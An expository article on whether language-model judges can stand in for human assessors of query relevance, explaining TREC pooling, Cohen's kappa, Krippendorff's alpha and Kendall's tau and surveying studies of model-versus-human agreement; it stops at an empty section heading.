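# Can language models replace human assessors in judging whether generated text is relevant to a query?

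## Relevance judgements and how agreement on them is measured

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with finding information in large collections of text. A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. Since 2023, several search engines have also shown users a written answer, which a large language model composes from retrieved documents. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). From the 1960s until recently, people read a system's output and judged whether it answered the query. Now another language model often does this, and whether it is a sound substitute depends on how closely its judgements match the ones people would have made. This match has to be measured carefully because people do not agree very closely with each other either.

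### What a relevance label records

A query is a short, incomplete expression of an *information need*, which is what a person wants to find out. A *relevance judgement* is a label that records whether, or how well, a text meets that need. The person who gives the label is an *assessor*, and a language model prompted to do the assessor's job is a *model judge*. Much of the field takes its wording from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) restates the TREC condition that a relevant document holds information that is "on-topic and of potential value to the user".

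For the query "do goldfish grow", Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke (2024), in *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers*, had several language models write an answer, then prompted the same models to write a wrong one. GPT-4's ordinary answer was that goldfish do grow, at a rate that depends on genetics, diet and environment, and can reach 12 to 14 inches. Its deliberately false answer was that they stay the same size from birth to death.

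Both answers address the question, whereas a sentence about what goldfish eat could be true and well written but tell the person nothing about growth. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes topical correctness, which is whether a statement falls within what the person wanted to know, from factual correctness, which is whether it is true. Faggioli and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an assessor should mark a page recommending lemons as a cure for cancer as non-relevant, although it matches the topic. TREC's phrase about potential value allows either reading. A person and a model may therefore disagree about the false goldfish answer because they apply different definitions of relevance, even if they read it equally well.

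The two goldfish answers are equally fluent. Gienapp and colleagues assume that model-written text is fluent and ask about clarity instead, for instance whether the register suits the query.

Source support is whether the document a sentence cites backs it up, regardless of whether the sentence is true. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST assessors judged this in the RAG track, one of the tasks within TREC. They labelled each sentence of an answer as having full, partial or no support from its first cited passage. Sentences without a citation automatically counted as unsupported, so GPT-4's goldfish answer would have failed on every sentence, although it was true and relevant. An answer can also cite a source that contradicts it. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Alaofi, Arabzadeh and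 colleagues, 2024) recounts how the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave an on-topic answer that allowed a customer to claim a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same site that required the claim beforehand. A tribunal allowed the customer's claim.

### How TREC turns labels into scores

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024), written from inside NIST, describes the standard procedure. The procedure starts with a fixed collection of documents and a set of *topics*. A topic is a written statement of an information need, longer and more explicit than a query. Every participating team runs its system on all the topics and submits the results. The full set of outputs from one system is called a *run*.

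No team of assessors can read millions of documents for each of fifty topics. The organisers therefore take only the top-ranked documents from each run, merge them and drop the duplicates. Researchers call the result a pool, and Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed the idea of pooling in 1975. The person who wrote the topic reads the pool and labels each document. Anything outside the pool counts as not relevant.

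Some relevance labels are a plain yes or no, while others are graded. The 2019 Deep Learning track used four grades, and the 2025 RAG track used five. The RAG track's organisers split each long query into smaller questions, and a passage earned a 2 for answering one of them, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more.

A program then looks up each document of a run in the file of labels. Precision is the share of returned documents with a relevant label, and recall is the share of all known relevant documents that the run found. nDCG@10, a common measure for graded labels, scores each of the first ten documents by its grade, gives less weight to those lower in the list, and divides the total by the score of the best possible ordering. The organisers average each run's results over the topics and rank the runs by that average.

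Relevance judgements rely on simplifications that the field has long acknowledged. One person's labels represent all users, and each document is assessed independently, so the tenth page to repeat a fact gets as much credit as the first. Even with these simplifications, judging takes considerable labour. Soboroff estimates that a typical track needs six contractors for two to four weeks, plus training and software. For TREC-8, Faggioli and colleagues report 50 topics, 129 participating systems, more than 86,000 pooled documents and over 700 assessor hours, at a cost of about 15,000 US dollars. This is roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

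Once the labels exist, though, a team can score a new system years later without hiring anyone, provided the system mostly returns documents that were in the pool. Slides from CLEF, a European counterpart of TREC, describe a way to test whether the labels are fair to new systems. The experimenter deletes every relevant document that only one team found, as if that team had never taken part, then scores all the runs again and sees how far the ranking moves. If it hardly moves, a team that didn't contribute to the pool would probably have got a fair score too.

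### Why generated text breaks the arrangement

The look-up works because a retrieved document is a fixed item, so one label serves every system that returns it. If two generative systems are asked about goldfish, however, they will write two different texts, and a new version of either system will write a third. Formally, Gienapp and colleagues describe a retrieval system as ordering a finite collection, and a generative model as in effect ordering the infinite set of all possible texts. Alaofi and colleagues conclude that near-complete labels are conceivable for retrieval but impossible for generation. Evaluators also cannot apply the old rule that unlabelled means not relevant, because almost every new answer would then score zero.

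One workaround is to reuse existing relevance labels by measuring similarity. Arabzadeh and colleagues converted generated answers, and passages that assessors had already marked relevant, into vectors of numbers and measured how close each answer was to the passages. They report results that support the method, which they checked using the deliberately false answers. The measure is still indirect, because closeness to a relevant passage is at best a sign that an answer is good. For example, "goldfish do grow" and "goldfish do not grow" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

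Another way is to record the assessors' knowledge in a form that can be reused to judge new answers. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, did this for a 2025 TREC track in which systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article. For each of 30 articles, three assessors researched the background and wrote questions a good report should answer, with short expected answers. One of them then merged the lists into at most ten questions. The same checklist can be used for new reports, but the existing labels cover only the reports already judged, so somebody still has to check each new report against every question. Zhang and colleagues built an automatic judge to do this for systems that arrive after the assessors have finished.

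Large evaluations can produce more text than human assessors can readily judge. In the 2025 RAG track, teams submitted 76 runs of written answers to 105 queries, with up to 400 words per answer. If every run covered every query, that makes 7,980 answers and as many as three million words. The fully manual scores that Upadhyay and colleagues report cover 20 runs on 22 queries, or 440 answers. Labels from a model can be much cheaper than human ones. Faggioli and colleagues paid about one cent per label from GPT-3.5 in February 2023, while an earlier task of similar scope had cost 25 cents per human label.

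### Agreement on single labels: Cohen's kappa

Suppose an assessor and a model judge each label the same 100 generated answers as relevant or not relevant, with this result:

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: relevant | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Human: not relevant | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 55 + 15 = 70 of the 100 answers, a raw agreement of 0.70. That is only 0.10 higher than the agreement between this assessor and a program that prints "relevant" every time without reading anything, which would match on 60 answers.

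Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of that kind. It takes the observed agreement P(A), subtracts the agreement P(E) that chance alone would produce, and divides by the largest gain over chance that was possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Chance agreement follows from the totals. The human marked 60% of the answers relevant and the model 80%. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both would come out relevant on 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 of the answers and both not relevant on 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. So P(E) is 0.56, and

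$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} = \frac{0.14}{0.44} \approx 0.32$$

The model's agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The program that always prints "relevant" gets a kappa of zero, and a judge that agrees less often than expected by chance gets a negative kappa.

Kappa doesn't show whether the model's errors are mostly lenient or mostly strict, but the table does. The model accepted 25 answers that the human rejected and rejected only 5 that the human accepted, so most of its errors were lenient. If those two numbers were swapped, the model would be too strict, but kappa would be the same.

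There is also more than one way to estimate chance agreement, P(E). *Assessing relevance*, a section of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, pools the two judges' totals before calculating it, because this is more conservative when one judge is systematically more generous. Here the pooled share of relevant labels is 0.70, so chance agreement rises to 0.58 and kappa drops to 0.29. Both methods are in use, so a difference of a few hundredths between two studies' kappas may reflect only the choice of method.

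Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the texts at random. As with kappa, perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, and alpha is also 0.29 for the table above. Alpha works with any number of assessors, even if some of them skipped some texts. It can also count a small difference between grades as a small disagreement, whereas plain kappa treats 4 versus 3 the same as 4 versus 0. Alpha is therefore often the more sensible choice with five grades and several assessors.

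### How far people agree with each other

Whether a kappa of 0.32 is good depends on the scale. The textbook's rule of thumb treats values above 0.8 as good agreement, 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a dubious basis for an evaluation. Faggioli and colleagues use a different scale, on which 0.26 is "fair" and 0.52 is "moderate". These labels are therefore nearly useless, and a kappa is meaningful only when compared with the kappa that two people reach on the same task.

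According to the textbook, agreement among TREC assessors normally falls between 0.67 and 0.8. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, for which eight retrieval researchers relabelled retrieved passages from the 2019 Deep Learning track, two for each of the 43 topics. Cohen's kappa between two people ranged from 0.28 to 0.47 when the four grades were collapsed to two, and from 0.11 to 0.27 on the full four grades. Agreement was harder to reach on this sample because it leaned towards passages with some claim to relevance, and people agree more easily on plainly irrelevant ones.

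The two researchers disagreed mainly because each topic in that collection is only a query, so they had to imagine who was searching and why. Carelessness explains little of the disagreement. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who knew all the terms and wanted only the specific types, and so rejected nearly everything. Their agreement on that query was barely above chance, though each set of labels was reasonable for the need the researcher had in mind.

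A model judge with a kappa of 0.32 would fall far below the textbook's standard but would be comparable to Parry and colleagues' researchers. To reach 0.8 against one assessor, the model would have to guess that assessor's private reading of the query, which a second human expert could not do. Parry and colleagues made the same point by entering their human labels in the competition as though they were search systems. Scored against the original assessors' labels, the best combination of human labels reached an nDCG@10 of about 0.81, where a perfect copy of the original labels would have scored 1.

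Human and model agreement need to be compared under the same conditions, because kappa shifts with the number of grades, the share of relevant texts in the sample and the detail of the topic. A human figure from one collection is therefore a poor benchmark for a model on another. Faggioli and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.26 on retrieved passages with 0.52 between two kinds of human judgement, but the second figure came from a similar experiment, not the same one. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain. A cleaner design has at least two people and the model label the same texts with the same instructions.

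### Agreement on rankings: Kendall's tau

For many purposes nobody cares about any single label. A developer wants to know whether system A is better than system B, and labels are a means to that end. The usual measure of agreement at this level is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite order, and n the number of systems, then

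$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose five systems rank A, B, C, D, E under human labels and A, C, B, D, E under a model judge's labels. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and only B and C are swapped, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Tau is easier to interpret as a share of pairs. If there are no ties, every pair belongs to either C or D, and tau equals one minus twice the share of pairs in opposite order. That share is therefore (1 − tau)/2. For the five systems, it is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.10, or one of the ten pairs. Even a high tau can leave many pairs in opposite order. The 2025 RAG track received 46 retrieval runs, which make 1,035 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 between two rankings of those runs would mean that about 52 pairs were in opposite order.

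Tau also gives every pair the same weight. If A and B had swapped places, tau would still be 0.8, even though a different system would rank first. Soboroff mentions variants that give more weight to the top of the ranking, and a proposal to count a swap only if the two systems differ significantly, but neither has replaced plain tau.

Agreement between people is the benchmark for system rankings too, and it is far higher than their agreement on single labels. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether TREC's rankings depended on who did the labelling. Each topic had three assessors, so choosing one assessor's labels for each topic gives an enormous number of equally legitimate answer keys. The rankings hardly changed from one key to another. A slide from NIST gives a mean tau of .938 between rankings from different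 sets of labels, while later papers quote Voorhees's result as .90 or 0.890. These figures all imply that between 3% and 6% of pairs of systems changed order.

Parry and colleagues repeated the exercise with their new labels and found a mean tau of 0.88 to 0.90, depending on whether the original assessors' labels were included. The people who made the new labels had kappas between 0.28 and 0.47.

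A tau of 0.9 has since become a pass mark. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), a test of a model judge on retrieved documents, reports values of 0.90 to 0.93 and treats 0.9 as the threshold for functional equivalence. But the appropriate threshold depends on the collection. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), on retrieval across languages, compares rankings from first and second human assessors and finds a tau of 0.83 for Chinese documents on nDCG@20, but only 0.65 for one of the other languages. The comparison used just 28 topics, which adds noise. Still, a model that reached 0.8 there might be doing as well as a second human assessor, while a model that reached 0.8 on Voorhees's collections would be doing clearly worse than one.

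### Why the two levels can part company

Systems are ranked by their average scores over many texts, so errors that affect all systems equally cancel out, but even a few errors that favour one system can bias the ranking.

A model judge that agrees more closely with a human assessor can still be worse at ranking systems. Suppose systems A and B each write 100 answers, and the assessor finds 60 of A's relevant and 50 of B's. A lenient judge accepts all of these plus 20 more from each system, so A still leads, 80 to 70. This judge agrees with the assessor on 80% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58. A second judge's only errors are wrongly accepting 15 of B's answers, which puts B ahead, 65 to 60, even though this judge agrees with the assessor on 92.5% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.85.

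Real evaluations show the same effect. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues tested how well TREC's system rankings held up without human labels by treating documents drawn at random from the pool as relevant. The best systems were ranked among the worst. Other researchers later explained that even random labels were biased, because they favoured systems that returned what most other systems returned, while the best systems stood out by finding relevant documents that the rest had missed.

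A high tau can also hide a consistent shift in one group of systems. In Parry and colleagues' study, the overall ranking held up well, but runs that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of an older keyword method fell significantly in rank under the new human labels.

In the 2025 RAG track, Upadhyay and colleagues labelled retrieved passages with a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These labels ranked whole retrieval runs in nearly the same order as human labels did, but scores on single queries scattered much more. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic labels for comparison with NIST's, and the best of them reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34. The two tests used different judges, so the comparison is not controlled, but the contrast is what one would expect if errors in individual labels partly cancel when averaged over many queries. Such labels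 are good enough for a developer choosing between two systems, but not for someone who needs to know whether a particular answer met a particular person's need, since that depends on a single judgement.

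## How well models judge a whole generated answer

A language model can read a query and a generated answer and give one verdict on the whole answer, much as a human assessor does. The evaluator has to decide what to put in the prompt, whether to show the model one answer or two, and how to turn its reply into a label. These decisions change the labels, so the measured agreement with human assessors depends on the procedure as well as the model.

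### From prompt to label

A typical prompt contains an instruction, a definition of the quality being judged, the query, the answer and a scale. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried three versions on news summaries in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. In the first, ChatGPT wrote a one-sentence reason and then a score from one to five. In the second, it picked one of five options, each with a short description, ranging from a totally irrelevant summary to one in which everything is relevant. Both are pointwise judgements, because the model sees one summary at a time. In the third, a pairwise version, the model saw two summaries of the same article and chose the more relevant one or called a tie. For generated answers, the query would replace the news article.

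ChatGPT's scores depended on how it was asked to rate the summaries. When it gave a reason before each score, it scored well below the human experts, and some of its reasons had nothing to do with the criterion. For example, it gave a low mark for fluency because details were missing. When the rating options came with descriptions, its scores were higher, and closer to the experts' on every criterion except relevance. On relevance, the reason-first scores ranked the summaries slightly more like the experts did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.45 against 0.38 for the described options. (Spearman's correlation compares rank orders and, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1.) A model and a person can therefore largely agree on which texts are better but still give them different scores.

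In pairwise judgement, the model picks the better of two answers, so it does not need a rating scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) compared this method with rating each answer separately, using three Gemini models to judge how well generated answers addressed a question in Romanian or English. In five of the six combinations of model and language, the model agreed with the human choice more often when it saw both answers together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in Romanian, agreement rose from 83% to 90%.

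They also tried an indirect method from Ragas, a framework for evaluating RAG systems. The model reads an answer and writes *n* questions that the answer would fit. A program then averages their similarity to the real query *q*:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(q, q'_i)$$

This did worse than direct comparison in five of the six combinations. But the Romanian figures are based on 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

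Comparing answers in pairs takes more judgements than scoring each one separately, since six answers make 15 pairs, and people don't always find it easier. In a pilot study for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), annotators could say whether a model-written turn in a conversation was reasonable but struggled to rank one reasonable turn above another, so the researchers settled on a yes-or-no question.

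A single prompt can also cover several criteria. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had models rate short explanations on eight criteria. They got their best results by asking for all eight ratings at once and including the human raters' guidelines word for word. This is cheaper than running eight separate prompts, but the model's rating on one criterion may influence its rating on the next.

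The model replies in text, and a program has to find the label in it. Brassard and colleagues searched the replies with fixed rules, used a language model when the rules failed, and inspected the remaining failures by hand. They lost fewer than 0.2% of the labels from three of their main models and 2.7% from the fourth. Some models had invented a label, such as "somewhat" for a yes-or-no question. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), which tested models on retrieved matches between images and captions, found no readable label in 1–4% of OpenAI o3's judgements and 7–14% of GPT-4o's. If those are mostly hard cases, leaving them out makes the model look more accurate than it is.

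In a pairwise prompt, the model may also favour an answer because of its position. The usual remedy is to run every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an answer wins only if the judge, GPT-5.1, chooses it both times. Swapping detects only position bias, so it would miss a judge that always chose the longer answer.

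### GPT-4o and the crowd on the same pairs

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) asked both people and a model to judge whether answers were relevant. They collected six answers, most close to 250 words long, for each of the 301 topics in the 2024 TREC RAG track. Hired writers used 20 retrieved passages to write a bulleted list, an essay and a news article on each topic, and GPT-4o wrote three more answers in the same styles from the same passages. They named the collection CrowdRAG-25.

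For 65 of the topics, crowd workers compared the six answers two at a time, which made 15 pairs per topic and 975 in total. The researchers also showed 377 of these pairs in reverse order, bringing the total to 1,352. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions, which gave 47,320 judgements. The relevance question was which response "better answers the query". The others covered ease of reading, consistent style, breadth, detail, how clearly the answer related different views to each other, and overall quality. Workers could call a tie on everything except overall quality.

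At first the workers barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19 averaged over the seven questions. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence from everyone's votes, and dropped roughly the weakest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing the people who disagree most always raises agreement.

The pairs also contributed to the low agreement. For 290 of them, about a fifth, the workers reached no majority on most of the questions, and alpha was −0.07, slightly worse than chance. When three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs, their alpha was only 0.03. On the other 1,062 pairs, the workers' corrected alpha was 0.48.

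People agreed more when they compared answers in pairs than when they rated them individually. In a smaller trial, workers rated 47 answers one at a time on a four-point scale. Even after the same correction for weak workers, alpha was only 0.21, about half the pairwise figure.

GPT-4o received the workers' instructions and judged the 377 pairs that people had seen in both orders. It judged each pair in both orders with two kinds of prompt, one with all seven questions and one with a single question, for a total of 10,556 judgements. The crowd figures below cover all 1,352 pairs after the correction. GPT-4o's figures measure its agreement with the crowd's combined label, a majority vote that gives competent workers more weight. All values are Krippendorff's alpha.

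| Which response... | Crowd with each other | GPT-4o with crowd, all questions at once | GPT-4o with crowd, one question at a time | GPT-4o with itself after swapping, one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| is easier to follow | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| has a more consistent style | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| covers more aspects | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
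| explains in more detail | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| relates different views more clearly | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| is better overall | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd workers never rose above 0.16. It was at chance on which response explains things in more detail, the question on which the workers agreed with each other most. Asking one question at a time raised the agreement between GPT-4o's relevance judgments in the two orders from 0.65 to 0.87, but barely increased its agreement with the workers. A model's judgments can therefore be highly repeatable and still agree with people's little more than chance would predict.

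GPT-4o's answers to the seven questions were also nearly interchangeable. Its relevance verdict correlated with its other six at 0.80 on average, and at 0.86 with separate prompts. The corresponding figure for the crowd workers was 0.42, but that is Kendall's tau, which tends to give lower values than the Spearman correlation used for GPT-4o. Gienapp and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o formed a general preference for one of the answers instead of judging each quality separately. A bias toward its own prose wouldn't by itself explain its disagreement with the workers, because they also rated GPT-4o's answers above the human ones.

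These results come from one 2024 model, GPT-4o, with a plain prompt and no worked examples. They are strong evidence against using GPT-4o this way, but weaker evidence about model judges in general.

### The criteria models judge worst

Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, tested models on clarification panes, which are questions with several clickable options that a search engine shows in response to an ambiguous query. The data contained 306 real Bing queries and 1,034 panes, and crowd workers had labeled it before the current generation of models existed.

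GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Cohere's Command R+ and the small open model Mistral 7B did five labelling tasks, following the same guidelines as the workers. In one task, they received all the panes for a query together and gave each a preference rating. In the other four, they received a single pane and rated its overall quality, its coverage of the query's possible meanings, the diversity of its options, or the order of those options. All ratings were on a scale of 1 to 5 and were compared with the majority vote of three workers.

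The measure was a weighted kappa that penalises each error by the square of its size, so scoring a 1 as a 5 counts sixteen times as much as scoring it as a 2. The table shows kappa first without and then with worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Command R+ | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.32 | 0.02, 0.25 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Overall quality | 0.18, 0.22 | 0.18, 0.26 | 0.09, 0.14 | 0.00, 0.03 |
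| Coverage | 0.28, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.26 | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.09 |
| Diversity | 0.26, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.06, 0.02 |
| Order of options | 0.16, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.01 |

The best result in the table is 0.38, for GPT-4o on coverage. Judging the order of the options was the hardest task for the two strongest models, and examples didn't help. In one of Tavakoli and Zamani's cases, the query is "iphone screen repair" and the options are an Apple store, a nearby service centre and a mail-in repair. Which option should come first depends on what most people with a broken phone want, which is hard to tell from the text of the pane.

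Consistency was again a poor predictor of accuracy. When Tavakoli and Zamani varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, Command R+ changed its overall quality grades the least, but its kappa was at most 0.14. Its grades were steady largely because it gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4. Rewording or shortening the prompt also changed the grades. On coverage, the standard deviation across prompt variants was about a quarter of a grade for GPT-4o and four-fifths of a grade for Mistral 7B.

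Earlier studies also found that agreement varied by criterion. Shen and colleagues used 1,200 summaries from 12 systems, and three experts had scored each summary. In their study, relevance means selecting an article's important content, which is related to answering a query but not the same. ChatGPT did worst on fluency, where its Spearman correlation with the experts was 0.29 when it gave a reason first. GPT-4's correlations were higher than ChatGPT's for fluency, at 0.50, and consistency with the source, at 0.56. Its correlations were lowest for coherence, at 0.43, and relevance, at 0.45, where it did no better than ChatGPT.

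GPT-4 also agreed less with the experts about relevance when the summaries were good. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between a system's quality and GPT-4's agreement with the experts on that system was −0.96. Some decline is expected, because a system's summaries are harder to rank when all of them are good. But simple word-overlap measures showed no significant decline on the same summaries, which suggests that GPT-4 itself had trouble with fine distinctions. This is a concern when judging current systems, because their answers are mostly competent.

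In ACORN, language models had trouble judging whether an explanation contained unnecessary information. Brassard and colleagues collected 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5, and five people rated each one. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the majority human rating on whether an explanation was related to the question, but only 0.46 on whether it contained unnecessary information. Mixtral 8x22B was the best of the four main models on unnecessary information, with a correlation of 0.54, and Gemma-2 27B reached 0.19.

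Brassard and colleagues also replaced one of the five people, chosen at random, with a model and measured agreement within the group again. On relatedness, alpha was 0.655 with five people and 0.666 when GPT-4o replaced one of them, so the model agreed with the others as well as another person would. On unnecessary information, alpha fell from 0.433 to 0.416. The relatedness result is less impressive given that people had marked 93% of the explanations as related. Most of the irrelevance in a generated answer is likely to be padding around a response that is broadly on topic, and the models found padding hard to judge.

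### Newer judges

Several newer tests show models matching people, mostly on tasks that spell out what to look for. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 generated answers, most of them from RAG systems, as failing, partly correct or correct. Three trained experts graded the same answers, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them. The researchers counted 27 of the models as human level or better. Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4.5 each had a kappa of 0.81 with the experts, GPT-4.1 had 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.77.

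The pass rule was fairly generous, since a model qualified if its kappa was less than one standard deviation below the human average, and that deviation came from only three pairs of experts. But several models did as well as the experts however the numbers are interpreted. This was probably because the models and experts were all given a reference answer, so they could compare two texts instead of having to decide what the person wanted.

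OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whole conversations about as well as people did. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini both reached a kappa of 0.68 on graded criteria, compared with 0.65 between human annotators. Four other models scored between 0.57 and 0.60. The study used 37 conversations, so a difference of 0.03 is too small to show that GPT-5 was better than a person.

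*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, a more recent OpenAI model, as a judge of responses from an assistant that serves a group of people. The model and three annotators each made 1,152 judgements by marking the responses against written criteria. GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 89.3% of the judgements, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.8% on average. However, the model's errors were all in the same direction, whereas people's errors would partly cancel out.

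Comparing those two percentages slightly favours the model, because a majority vote smooths out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about this, after its judges agreed with the majority more than the annotators agreed with each other. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, o3's kappa with single annotators, which is the fairer comparison, was 0.57 to 0.61, just below the annotators' 0.64 to 0.68 with each other. GPT-5.6-sol did better on this check, agreeing with the strictest annotator 91.5% of the time, more often than that annotator agreed with the other two.

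Some reports of high agreement are based on a lax measure. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) grades the relevance of generated search responses on a five-point scale and counts the judge as agreeing if its grade is within one point of the human median. Two people picking grades at random would agree 52% of the time under this rule, and a judge that gave every response a 4 would agree whenever the human median was 3 or higher.

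A newer or generally stronger model isn't always the better judge. GPT-5 led the in-car test but had the lowest agreement of the four models in the drug-discovery test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall and Claude Opus 4.7 led on some components. In Creanga and Dinu's Romanian test, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people in 90% of pairs, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 80%. In English, the older model matched people in 73% of pairs and the newer one in 92%. In 2026, Subasic and colleagues still found single models unreliable at judging conversation turns. They got about 30% higher correlation with people by combining several signals.

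The gap has therefore narrowed, and the best models have closed it on tasks with a reference answer or explicit criteria. The evidence is weaker for judging which response better answers a query without either. Creanga and Dinu's test comes closest to this task, but Gemini wrote both answers in each pair, and one was evasive by design. Choosing between a full answer and an evasive one is much easier than choosing between two competent answers, which the CrowdRAG-25 judges usually had to do. None of the newer tests repeats the CrowdRAG-25 comparison with a stronger model.

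### Whether noisy human labels explain the disagreement

Defenders of model judges can blame the human labels. If crowd workers agree with each other at only 0.19, they may be too unreliable to serve as a standard, and a model that disagrees with them might be right.

Random errors by people would indeed lower a good judge's score, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that the right answer to a question is equally often yes and no, and that each worker independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Then

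$$\kappa_{\text{worker, worker}} = (1-2e)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{perfect judge, worker}} = 1-2e$$

If *e* is 0.2, two workers would have a kappa of 0.36 with each other, and a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.60 with either of them. So if human error were the only problem, a good judge would agree with workers more than the workers agree with each other.

By a rough estimate, GPT-4o, by contrast, scored less than half of what an ordinary extra worker would when compared with the workers' majority vote. On the 377 pairs it judged, the workers' uncorrected alpha for the relevance question was 0.17. Treating alpha as kappa, that implies that each worker was wrong on about 29% of pairs and that a majority vote of five would be wrong on about 16%. A sixth worker of the same ability would then reach a kappa of roughly 0.28 against that vote, while GPT-4o reached 0.10 to 0.12. The estimate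 is rough because workers could also call a tie and their errors were surely not independent.

In the ACORN ratings, human inconsistency does not explain why GPT-4o had trouble judging whether an explanation contained unnecessary information. If noisy labels were the cause, models should do worst on the criteria people agree on least. People agreed less about whether an explanation was well written (alpha 0.365) or factual (0.399) than about whether it contained unnecessary information (0.433), yet GPT-4o's correlation with the majority rating was 0.61 and 0.69 on the first two and 0.46 on unnecessary information.

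Models have also failed to match careful human labels. The experts who rated the summaries used by Shen and colleagues agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.713, but GPT-4's relevance scores correlated with theirs at only 0.45. Crowd labels for relevance are not always noisy. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), 109 crowd workers rated turns from nine conversational systems and agreed on relevance at an alpha of 0.61.

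The objection is sound for near-identical answers. When neither five workers nor three researchers can settle which of two responses is better, a model's disagreement with the final label isn't evidence that it judged poorly. The objection also partly holds for vague queries like the one about dysarthria, though a model should still do as well as another person who has to guess what the searcher wanted.

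*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that last requirement into a formal test of whether a model may replace a human annotator, using a modest set of human labels. It needs the same people to label every item, which large projects can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that condition. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and checks that agreement within the mixed group is not meaningfully lower than among people alone. About 100 items are often enough. However, because the standard is agreement among people, a model could pass where workers agree at 0.19 and still give labels too unreliable to use for a single answer.

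## What the judge is told about the task

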